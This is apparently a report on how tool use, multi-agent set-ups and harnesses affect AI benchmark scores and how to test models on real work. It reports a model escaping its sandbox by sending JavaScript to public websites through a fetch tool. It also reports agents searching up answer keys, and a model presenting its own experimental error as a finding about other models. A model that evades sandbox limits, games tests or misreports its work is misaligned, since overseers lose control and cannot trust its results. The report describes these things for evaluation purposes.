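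Replacing the forum with a manager made teams worse on the three tasks for which Wang and colleagues describe the results in detail. The other agents had to wait for the manager and could share discoveries only through it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* seems to conflict with this result, because errors spread more in its teams without a central check. The scoring program may explain the difference, since it catches bad solutions without a manager.

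Stronger models gained less here too. Teams clearly helped DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on hard tasks, but it had little left to gain on easy ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored well and varied little between runs, so running it several times added little. Teams of the much smaller Qwen model did better than five GPT-5.6 Sol agents on four of eight tasks at the same cost.

### What the extra answers cost

TUMIX and similar methods use roughly 100 times as many tokens as a single answer. If a direct answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro cost one cent, answering 100 HLE questions directly would cost $1 and yield about 22 correct answers, while TUMIX would cost about $100 and yield about 32. The direct method would cost less than five cents per correct answer, but each additional correct answer from TUMIX would cost more than $9. That may be reasonable for a research question or an expensive decision, but not for routine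 requests.

The real difference may be larger, because Chen and colleagues count model calls and tokens but not the cost of the tools. Agents working in parallel can send nearly the same query many times. In *Cost-effective Agent Test-Time Scaling*, Daruki, Hsu and colleagues (2026) identify repeated tool calls as a main reason parallel search agents are expensive, and combine tokens and tool calls in one measure of cost. Waiting time grows more slowly than cost because the agents in a round run at the same time, but each round lasts as long as its slowest agent.

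A smaller group of well-chosen agents can be much cheaper to run. Kankariya and Arık removed agents that didn't suit the task, which cut token use by up to 85% and improved accuracy. But a developer needs test questions similar to the real ones to know which agents to remove.

Another way to save money is to run two or three varied agents first and add more only if they disagree. This would avoid most of the cost on easy questions, but it would miss errors the agents share. With Gemini 3 Flash, PoTRE's four agents agreed on almost half of the HLE questions, and nearly half of those shared answers were wrong.

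## Measuring how much the tools contribute

Many published comparisons change something besides the tools, so some of the difference in results may not come from code execution. Stump and colleagues' search-only run also used a different effort setting, and the training may have differed in Lin and Xu's experiment.

### Four set-ups for one model

A fair test gives the same model the same questions with no tools, with an interpreter, with a search engine and with both. The weights, harness, effort setting, grader and token budget stay the same. Suppose the model gets these percentages right:

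| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Without code | 40 | 48 |
| With code | 46 | 58 |

The interpreter adds 6 points on its own and 10 when the model can also search. The difference, (58 − 48) − (46 − 40) = 4 points, is called the interaction, the part of the gain that depends on having both tools, as when a model computes with figures it has looked up. A developer who tests the model only with neither tool and with both sees an 18-point gain and can't tell which tool to pay for. Chen and colleagues removed one tool at a time from TUMIX, but TUMIX is a group of agents instead of a single one.

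The token budget should include everything the tools return. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, runs on Humanity's Last Exam have the same cap of one million tokens with and without tools. Under a shared cap, a model without tools may still stop after 50,000 tokens while one that searches uses 500,000, so testers should report how many tokens each set-up used. If an attempt with tools uses three times as many tokens as one without, a majority vote among three attempts without tools is a fairer comparison than a single attempt.

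Each set-up also needs many attempts per question, to separate problems the tool makes solvable from problems it only makes easier. If c of n attempts are correct, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 4 correct attempts out of 16, pass@4 is 1 − 495/1,820, or about 73%.

Code execution and web search are hard to separate because either tool can sometimes be used as the other. An interpreter with network access can download web pages, so it is also a search tool. In internal testing, Anthropic found that a model that could fetch any web address it wrote could also run code, by sending its own JavaScript to public websites that would run it outside Anthropic's sandbox. A "search only" run could therefore have included code. The fetch tool now opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation.

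Switching a tool off can also exaggerate its value if the model has learned to depend on it. An early version of the TRICE model scored 20 points lower when answering in text after it was trained only on solutions with code. Comparing the trained model with and without a tool shows whether to switch the tool on, but judging whether the training was worthwhile also requires testing the original model in text.

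### What 30 problems can show

If a model's true accuracy is p, the standard error of a single run on n problems is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 50% on the 30 problems of one year of AIME, the standard error is √(0.25/30), or 9.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about twice that on each side, from 32% to 68%. The difference between two such independent scores has a standard error of 12.9 points, so a tool would have to add about 25 points for the gain to be clearly distinguishable from chance.

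Using the same problems in both runs allows a more sensitive comparison, based only on the problems that one set-up solves and the other misses. If code made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to favour either set-up. With five such problems, all would favour the same set-up 6.3% of the time, and with six, 3.1% of the time. So even if the run with code solves every problem that the other run solves, it must solve six more, or 20 points, to pass the usual 5% threshold.

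Interactions are even harder to measure because they combine four scores. If the scores' errors are independent, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of one score, or about 18 points on one year of AIME. On the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam it is about 2 points, so the 4-point interaction above would be barely detectable.

Repeated runs remove some of this error. With K runs per problem, the squared standard error of the average score is

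V/n + W/(nK)

where V is the variance of the success rates across problems and W is the average of p(1 − p) within each problem. More runs shrink only the second term. Suppose the model solves a third of the problems 90% of the time, a third 50% of the time and a third 10% of the time. One run has a standard error of 9.1 points and 32 runs have one of 6.1, but no number of runs gets it below 6.0.

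The remaining error comes from the choice of problems, since next year's exams might contain fewer that suit a program. Enough runs can show whether code helped on these 30 problems, but not how much it would help on others. The same formula works for the gain if it uses the difference in each problem's success rate between the two set-ups instead of the success rate itself. Problems that are equally hard with and without the tool then add no error. Repeating a run also doesn't correct for a wrong answer key, an answer the model finds online or a harness that favours one set-up.

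Anthropic reports a case where most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks, each model solves two thirds of the tasks either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. Even after 10 to 12 attempts per task, the standard error was 3.5 to 4.5 points. For the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic reports a standard error of only 1.6 to 2 points. Those tests had 660 to 990 attempts, and the first formula gives almost exactly the same standard error for that many separate tasks. Anthropic may have counted repeated attempts at one task as if they were new tasks, in which case the real uncertainty is larger.

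Reporting the best score from several settings also biases the result upward. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, for instance, gives each model's highest score at any effort level. If six settings were equally good and each score had 2 points of independent random error, the highest would be about 2.5 points too high on average.

### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

Developers publish scores with and without tools more often for Humanity's Last Exam than for any other test. The exam is meant to exclude questions that a quick search could answer, which makes it harder for tools to raise the score. The first four rows below come from a web summary, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, with one later correction to Opus 4.6. The next three come from the Fable 5.1 card. The last comes from LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, which quotes DeepSeek's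 own figures. The final column divides the gain from tools by the percentage of questions the model got wrong without them.

| Model | No tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) | Gain as share of errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0 | 53.0 | 13.0 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4 | 51.4 | 7.0 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8 | 52.1 | 12.3 | 20 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 | 18 |
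| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8 | 63.8 | 6.0 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6 | 63.6 | 7.0 | 16 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9 | 65.0 | 4.1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7 | 60.0 | 17.3 | 30 |

Among Anthropic's models, the gain fell from 13.0 points in February 2026 to 4.1 in September. The last column also fell by half, so the decline is not explained by later models having fewer errors to correct. With 2,500 questions, the standard error of each gain is about 1.4 points at most. The overall decline is therefore too large to be due to chance, though the order of Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Opus 5 could easily be due to chance.

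Part of the decline may come from changes in the test, because a smaller token allowance could have lowered the score with tools. In the runs with tools, Mythos Preview could use up to three million tokens and summarised its context every 50,000, while Fable 5.1 could use up to one million and did not summarise its context.

Another possible cause is that newer models were trained on some of the questions, which would raise their scores without tools and leave less for search to add. The evidence here doesn't show that this happened, but the questions have been public since early 2025.

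DeepSeek's model goes against the trend. Without tools it scored about as well as Opus 4.6, but tools raised its score by four points more than they raised Opus 4.6's. The reason is hard to judge because DeepSeek doesn't describe the tools in detail.

For newer models, only scores with tools are easy to find. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists scores with tools of 74.2% for Fable 5.2, 67.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra. It gives no score for Gemini 4 Carbon and no scores without tools. OpenAI's page also gives GPT-6 Astra's score only with tools. On Anthropic's page, Fable 5.2 scored 8.6 points higher than Fable 5.1, which is twice the gain that Fable 5.1 got from its tools. The improvement could come from better searching, more knowledge in the weights or both. The gap between scores with and without tools was narrowing at Anthropic up to September, but these figures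 don't show whether that continued to November.

All of Anthropic's scores with tools combine search, page fetching and code execution, so none of them can be divided between code and search.

On other tests, the gain from tools can be under 3 points or over 50. ArXivMath takes research questions from recent mathematics papers. On its 49 problems for June 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards) scored 91.3% without tools and 93.9% with them, a difference of 5 correct answers out of 196 over four runs. On Chartography, a set of 100 questions about specialised charts, Fable 5.1 went from 42.6% to 86.2% when it could crop the image and analyse it with code, and Opus 5 went from 29.6% to 83.0%. The two models differed by 13 points without tools but only 3 with them. Fable 5.1 gained less from the tools mainly because it was better at reading charts without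 them.

Scores from different developers are less comparable than they look. In July 2026, Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* listed results for the full test separately from results for its 2,158 text-only questions, because people often confuse the two. Grok 4 Heavy scored 44.4% on the full test and 50.7% on the text-only questions, a difference of 6.3 points, which is more than Fable 5.1 gained from using tools.

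The DRACO paper, which introduces a test of research reports, found that changing the grading model could also shift scores by 10 to 25 points, though the systems stayed in the same order.

It may also be unclear which model answered a question. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that safety filters on Claude Fable 5 refused some test questions or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On GPQA Diamond, the testing company Vals AI measured a score of 93.2% when Opus 4.8 retried the refused questions and 55.6% when refusals counted as failures. If search results trigger such a filter more often than the questions alone do, the weaker model will answer more of the questions in the run with tools.

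### When a search finds the answer key

After researchers publish test questions, people copy the files to other sites, print sample questions with their answers in papers, and discuss them on blogs. Search engines index all of this, as Zoom warns about Humanity's Last Exam. An agent that searches for a distinctive phrase from a question may therefore find the question and its answer. The problem is more direct for ArXivMath, because its questions come from the abstracts of public papers and a good search could find the abstract.

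Contamination through search raises only the score with tools, so it makes the tools look more useful. Contamination through training raises the scores with and without tools, and usually narrows the gap between them. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos 5.1's training data may include some of the abstracts behind ArXivMath's June problems.

A rough calculation shows how much cheating would raise the score. If a share s of the questions leak, and the model would have answered a share a of those correctly anyway, the score rises by s(1 − a). If 2% of the questions leak and a = 60%, the score rises by 0.8 points. At the same a, about one question in ten would have to leak to account for Fable 5.1's entire 4.1-point gain.

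Anthropic found far fewer cases of cheating when it rechecked Claude Opus 4.6. An improved detection system flagged three instances that the first review had missed, and in February 2026 Anthropic (2026) lowered the model's score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0%. A better review might find more instances.

The simplest defence is a blocklist. For the Fable 5.1 tests, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss Humanity's Last Exam in both the search tool and the page fetcher. Blocking both matters because a search result's short extract can contain the answer even if the agent can't open the page. But a blocklist covers only known sources, and someone can later post a copy at a new address. Zoom notes that blocking only Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing datasets, isn't enough. A very broad list also removes pages that the agent could have used legitimately.

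Anthropic also has Claude Opus 5 read every transcript and flag answers that seem to come from a page about the test. Confirmed cases count as wrong. This can catch pages missing from the blocklist, but a reviewer may not recognise an answer that a blog repeats without naming the test. Marking them all wrong may also slightly understate the model's ability, because it might have answered some of those questions correctly without the page.

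A third approach replaces the live web with a fixed collection of documents. BrowseComp-Plus does this for questions from BrowseComp. Every agent searches the same pages, so testers can exclude copies of the answer key, repeat a run months later, and change the search engine without changing the model. Jin and colleagues gained similar advantages by using a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

However, a fixed collection doesn't stop the model from using answers it memorised in training. It has to contain the documents needed for each answer, and these may be easier to find among a limited number of pages than on the web. It also leaves out much of what makes searching the web difficult, such as pages that change, contradict each other or are written to deceive the agent. Running the same agent on the fixed collection and the live web would show how much these factors affect its results, though leaks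 would also contribute to any difference.

### The harness can matter more than the tool

The clearest example of a harness effect comes from ARC-AGI-3 and involves neither web search nor an interpreter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games with no instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. Its organiser, ARC Prize, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in a harness adapted to OpenAI's system.

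The two harnesses differ in what the model can keep as it plays. In the standard one, it carries forward notes that it chooses to write. The adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The headline scores come from different effort settings, but ARC Prize tested both harnesses at every level:

| Effort | Score, standard (%) | Score, adapted (%) | Cost, standard ($ thousand) | Cost, adapted ($ thousand) |
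|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 50 | 23 |

The harness made a difference of 35.9 points at maximum effort and 80.5 points at low effort. The adapted harness was also cheaper at every level. On the games the model solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapted one, perhaps because it didn't have to work out the same things again from its notes.

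Both scores are useful. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, which suits comparisons between models. The adapted harness is closer to what a customer would get from OpenAI's product. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels, but OpenAI's launch page lists only Astra's 99.9%, next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. According to a footnote, Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness with two changed settings. Readers who miss the footnote will credit Astra with a 92-point improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, although it scored 62.7% in the standard harness.

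ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness that let it execute code. Astra wrote separate programs for one maze game to find a route, fight guards and predict patrols. ARC Prize treats the results from this harness as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter.

Tests of search and code can have the same problem if the set-up with tools also has better memory. Mythos Preview's set-up with tools, for example, included context summarising. To isolate the effect of the tools, the text-only model would need the same summarising and three million tokens.

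### A checklist for reading a result

- Find the score without tools for the same model, at the same effort setting. If there isn't one, the result measures the whole system.
- See which tools were on. A gain from "tools" may come entirely from search or entirely from code.
- Compare the tokens and attempts each set-up actually used, as well as the limits.
- Convert the gain into a number of questions. On one year of AIME, 10 points is three problems.
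- Check whether repeated runs used new problems or the same ones, and whether the developer picked the best setting afterwards.
- For search, look for a blocklist covering both results and pages, a review of transcripts and the number of cases it found.
- Make sure the harness, grader, question set and treatment of refusals match. Whether the test predicts useful work is a separate question.

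## Testing beyond competition mathematics

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI runs. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch has since revised the problems, but the revisions are very unlikely to explain a rise that large. The scores on OpenAI's launch page are consistent with a set of 41 problems, of which Astra would have missed only one.

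The same page lists a score of 41.4% for Astra on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. Astra failed more than half of these tasks, even though it solved nearly every problem in a research-level mathematics test.

Other benchmarks in this field are also close to their ceilings. Astra scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond and 91.5% on BrowseComp, and TRICE-30B, a fairly small open model, had already reached 99.2% on AIME 2025. At that level, a better interpreter or search strategy can barely raise the score. Harder mathematics tests exist, and Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* mentions one built from unsolved research problems. But results on such a test are weak evidence of whether a model can prepare a price quote.

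### What an exam question leaves out

A competition problem fits in a paragraph, includes every fact the solver needs, and has one answer that a program can check. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews three tests that are closer to ordinary work. One is GDPval, which OpenAI built from 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to send a customer a quote. The model receives the request and a spreadsheet of prices, but has to find the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web before producing its own spreadsheet, and a mistake in either the search or the calculation would make the quote wrong.

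Real folders also contain files that are irrelevant to the task. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, deliberately includes such files in its 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. In one task, the model has to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law, but the folder also holds another client's papers and privacy laws from outside Europe. An answer based on one of those laws is wrong even if it quotes the law accurately.

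A small chance of error at each step adds up over a long task unless the model detects and corrects its mistakes. Competition problems can also need long chains of reasoning, but they never require the model to take actions such as sending an email or overwriting a file.

The results are also harder to grade, because two reasonable methods can lead to different conclusions. On AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work listed on Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 61.8% on the rubric and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61.2%. But their Elo ratings, which normally come from head-to-head comparisons, were 1611 and 1800. With a gap that wide, Claude Opus 5.5 should win about 75% of the time, so the judges evidently cared about something the rubric didn't measure.

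Even these tests mostly leave out vague requests. All three that Brand and Burnham reviewed give the full assignment in a single message, so the model can't ask what the client wants. OpenAI describes Astra as asking focused questions when the answer could change the outcome, but a single-message test can't reward that. The tax test described in Surge AI's *HANDBOOK.md Agents* goes a little further by requiring the agent to spot issues that the client may have overlooked. It has 50 assignments spread over 1,789 files. The strongest model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of attempts, where a pass meant meeting 95% of the rubric.

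### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients. The clients paid an average of $600 per project, and the freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours on each. One project, which took the freelancer 60 hours, is to turn photographs of a set of earbuds into a 3D model and five product animations. Another is to arrange a song for a particular list of instruments. The agent gets the client's brief and files and can use the web. Human judges then compare its work with the freelancer's, and the agent succeeds if they find it at least as good.

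In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). By February 2026, the top score was 4%, from Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's page now lists 17.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 41.3%, or about 99 projects, for Claude Fable 5.2. The standard error of Fable 5.2's score is about 3 points at this sample size, so its lead over the others is far too large to be due to chance.

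Some of the early failures came from the harness. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. Photoshop doesn't run on the Linux desktop that some of them used, and others had to use a separate video model that rendered text badly. The organisers then extended the time limit and installed more software, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%, so most of the later improvement probably came from the models, although harness changes since February may have helped.

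Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% applies only to the projects tested and isn't an estimate of the share of remote jobs it can do. The organisers chose projects that people could judge by looking or listening, so the set leans heavily towards design, video and audio. The briefs are complete, and no client changes the requirements partway through. Brand and Burnham also point out that little is known about how the judges worked, including whether they assessed projects as paying customers would or by superficial appearance.

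### Epoch AI's trial of its own work

Epoch AI tested models more directly by giving them its own staff's work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models each attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

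Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees, but Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task. If a report has to meet 20 criteria and a model meets each one independently 65% of the time, the chance of meeting all 20 is about 0.02%. Even at 95% per criterion, it is only 36%. Criteria aren't independent in practice, because a bad report tends to fail several at once, but a model can still score well on a rubric for a long time before anyone can use its work unedited.

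The models did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended work. Astra designed a pilot experiment to test other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

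Newer models also fall short. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that none of the six models tested, including the two in the title, met Epoch's standard for employees.

Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops tasks once models master them will always look mostly unsolved, and its score will understate how much of the job a model can take over. The examples are also more informative than the averages because there are only 11 tasks, all from one organisation.

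### GDPx

*GDPx*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers specialist work with 206 tasks that fourteen specialised data companies helped make. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that most of the early revenue from AI will come from fields that can pay for the strongest models, so they chose eleven domains, including chip design, biology, finance, law and AI research, and left out others such as government and real estate.

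When GDPx launched in early November 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 26 November GPT-6.2 Astra was first with 19.3%, Claude Fable 5.2 second with 16.4% and Gemini 4 Carbon fifth with 10.9%. If all tasks count equally, the gap between the top two is about six tasks, which could easily be due to chance.

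The low scores depend partly on the grading. Finance and law tasks are graded all-or-nothing by default, and at launch nearly every model scored exactly zero on them. To learn more from these two domains, Kan and colleagues also publish a version with partial credit. That version leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, where safety filters stop some models from finishing tasks. For a developer who needs a model for biology, the results with the filters on are more useful, because the filters will also apply in practice.

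The average also doesn't show the large differences between domains. At launch, GPT-6 Astra led in AI research and materials science, Opus 5.5 in trading, hardware and chip design, and Gemini 4 Carbon in biology and software engineering. Because the makers wanted tasks that current models mostly fail, 19.3% is not an estimate of how much of the work in these fields a model can do.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

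Models can also fail at things most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google DeepMind and other Google teams, tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, grouped into sets of four closely related prompts. One prompt shows a photograph and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them.

The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the prompts correctly in a single attempt. Their family pass@4, which requires one success in a family, was 100%. On the measure that requires consistent success across a family, they averaged 85.8%. Occasional independent mistakes would produce a drop of about this size, since 0.96^4 is about 85% and 0.98^4 is about 92%. The weakest model scored 18.6%.

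These figures overstate how often models fail easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also chose prompts on which a failure would look absurd.

The exam allowed no outside tools, but tools would help only partly, if at all, with most of the failures. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. Web search would not help a model count the mugs in an image. An interpreter can crop and enlarge an image, which greatly improved scores on the charts in Chartography, and it can read the colour of a pixel once the model has found the right letter on a neon sign. However, the model still has to recognise visual details itself, such as a faint wisp of steam.

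Some of the text failures would be easier to fix than others. At least 96 of the prompts involve arithmetic, manipulating symbols by rule or following strict formatting instructions, and a short program can often do or check these tasks. Another 24 test common sense or cause and effect, and if the model misunderstands one of these, a program it writes will repeat the mistake.

### Which failures come from the tools

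The mistakes in Epoch's trial were mostly failures of judgement. Astra's experiment ran with the token budget it was given, but that budget was badly set and the result was then misread. Asking why 22% of the runs were blank would have helped more than better code execution, which would have made no difference. Fable 5.1's chart also showed poor judgement about how much a reader can take in.

Counts of failures by cause are scarce. A reader's comment under Hong and colleagues' article quotes a breakdown for the early Remote Labor Index results, in which 45.6% of the failures were below professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. Problems with files and software could explain many of the incomplete or malformed results. They are less likely to explain work below professional standard, though a poor substitute for Photoshop can also make work look unprofessional.

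When tools do cause a failure, the reason may be the developer's choice of tools. The harness for APEX-Agents offers 79 tools, many of which only wrap ordinary Python libraries for editing documents. Brand and Burnham suspect that models would do better if they could use those libraries directly, without first learning a new set of commands.

Failures caused by unclear aims are the hardest to count because most of these tests remove unclear aims in advance. Every score also measures a whole system, so it doesn't show how many projects a model completed because it could run code or search.

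### Does practice on mathematics carry over?

If tool training on mathematics carried over fully to other work, models with similar mathematics scores should do about equally well on other tasks. OpenAI's launch page gives scores, in percentages, that allow a rough comparison.

| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 | AutomationBench | Terminal-Bench-Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6 | 41.4 | 64.6 |
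| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8 | 31.4 | 52.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8 | 17.4 | 21.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0 | 18.1 | 22.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2 | 26.9 | 30.0 |

Astra came first on all three tests, so the skills are at least somewhat related. But Fable 5.1 only matched Fable 5 in mathematics, while it more than doubled Fable 5's score on scientific research tasks. Opus 5 was the weakest of the five models in mathematics but beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the other two tests.

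Fable 5.1's score includes some work by Opus 5. According to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, Fable 5.1's safety filters refused steps in 260 of the 657 tasks, and Opus 5 completed those steps. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a similar split between mathematics and other work, using Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. Astra set a record of 170 for mathematics but scored 164 for software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

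These comparisons can't isolate the effect of training, because the companies don't disclose what they trained each model on. A proper experiment would train one copy of a model on mathematics with an interpreter and another on mixed work, with equal compute, and then give both the same freelance projects. The closest experiments used smaller tasks and had mixed results. After training on mathematics, TRICE-30B improved in science and programming, but Li, Xu and colleagues' models improved very little on science questions. Broader training carried over to new puzzles in *R1-Code-Interpreter*, while DeepSeek's training in search and code environments didn't carry over to other tools. None of these results supports the idea that solving more competition problems teaches a model to manage a client's project.

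Mathematics is still useful for training because it provides exact rewards with very little computation. It also encourages good habits, such as checking results. The TRICE model that counted necklaces by one method confirmed the total by another, as a careful analyst would with a sales figure. Mathematics also lets a model practise writing and repairing code before it has to deal with messy files or unreliable web pages.

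Exact rewards are a weaker argument for using competition mathematics than they used to be. Zapier grades AutomationBench by comparing the final state of the software with fixed criteria, so no model or person has to judge the result. Similar tasks could give a model exact rewards for practical work.

Models also learn some assumptions from competition problems that are wrong elsewhere, such as that the question has an answer and that every number in it is reliable. If the reward is +1 or −1 for the final answer, a model earns nothing extra by pointing out that a request is ambiguous. Astra had solved nearly all of FrontierMath but still mistook an error in its own set-up for a discovery.

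Mathematics therefore seems best suited to an early stage of training, when the model learns to run code and check the output. The failures in Epoch's trial show that models also need practice on tasks where they have to decide what to measure and whether the result makes sense.

### Choosing a test for an intended use

The scores on work-like tests count very different things, so a developer should start with what a percentage means.

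| Test | Work covered | What the score counts | Best score reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, mostly media and design | Work at least as good as a professional's | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| GDPval | Office tasks in 44 occupations | Work that experts prefer or rate equal to a professional's | 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law, with irrelevant files | Results that an AI judge accepts against a rubric | 30% (February 2026) |
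| Epoch's trial | Epoch's own research and design | Criteria met | 65% (October 2026) |
| GDPx | Eleven specialist fields | Results on very hard tasks, all-or-nothing in finance and law | 19.3% (November 2026) |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | Correct final state of the software | 53.9% (November 2026) |

A company that wants product animations will learn more from the Remote Labor Index than from GDPx, and one that wants to update customer records should start with AutomationBench. But a public test can only narrow the choice. A better test uses a few dozen of the company's own finished tasks with their original files, including the irrelevant ones, and has the people who normally receive the work judge the results. It should use the same harness, tools and safety filters as the final product.

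Tasks that depend on search can go out of date. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of GDPval's tasks assume a date that has now passed, such as a task to forecast the energy market for the first half of 2025. An agent with web access can look up what happened instead of forecasting it. Two of the public tasks also relied on web pages that no longer opened. A fixed collection of pages, like the one in BrowseComp-Plus, avoids both problems.

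The right measure depends on what happens to the output. If nobody will check it, the developer should run each task several times and count only the tasks that succeed every time. If someone will check it, the time this takes matters as much as the success rate. Suppose a job takes a person H hours, checking the model's version takes c hours, and a share a of the results is acceptable. If the person redoes every rejected job from scratch, the expected time is

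c + (1 − a) · H

which is less than H only when a is greater than c/H. At a success rate of 41.3%, a 29-hour project is worth delegating if checking takes less than about 12 hours. A one-hour report that takes 40 minutes to check needs a success rate above 67%. Repairing a rejected draft may be quicker than starting again, which lowers these thresholds, while any error the checker misses raises them. The cost of running the model comes on top.
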